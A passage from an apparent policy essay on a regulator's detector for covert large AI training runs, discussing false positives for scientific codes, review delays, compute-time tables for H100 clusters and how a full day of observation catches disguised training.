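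A scientist who thinks the detector will keep flagging ocean models needs more detail. A cleared expert could examine the current version of the detector, and a neutral laboratory could test it on several ocean codes. The laboratory would have to limit the number of tests for each applicant, because Petrie and Aarne warn that a determined violator could keep modifying a forbidden program until the detector no longer flagged it.

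The regulator could also publish the number of flags it raises on each type of scientific program and the share that reviewers later reject. This would reveal little about how the detector works. Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare but do not set a maximum rate, and scientists could use the published figures to argue about what it should be.

Secret evidence can justify asking a user a question or sending an inspector, since an honest user loses little from either. A regulator that wants to throttle or shut down a job for days should have evidence it can show the user.

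### Does delay help a real violator?

Every hour of questions and appeals gives a developer who is secretly training a model more computing time. The size of this risk depends on the number of chips, so throttling before review may not always be necessary. One way to limit the risk is to give reviewers a tenth of the time the job would need to complete a forbidden run. If we cautiously assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the times would be as follows.

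| H100s in the job | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | A tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 229 days | 23 days |
| 2,000 | 59 days | 6 days |
| 8,000 | 15 days | 35 hours |
| 24,000 | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 3 hours |

The three steps between the automatic check and a pause take 36 hours in the procedure above, long enough for an 8,000-chip violator to complete about 10% of a forbidden run. The regulator would also have to count the computing done before the flag. A job that had already run for ten days could be two-thirds of the way to the limit, and reviewers would have to make sure it did not cross the limit during the review. The count should continue across related jobs and repeated appeals, or a violator could reset it by renaming the job.

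Waiting can also produce better evidence. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation caught at least 87% of the runs using it. In their small-scale training tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. A violator who kept it up during a review would therefore gain less from the delay than one who trained without it for the same number of chip-hours.

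This approach does not work for a job on 100,000 chips. Three hours is too short for a proper review, and an inspector might still be travelling when the time ran out. For jobs of that size, a regulator has good reason to require permission before the start and to stop the chips if permission expires. Few simulations use that many chips, so this rule would affect little scientific work. Centres that run such simulations could get approval when they book the machine, months before the job begins.
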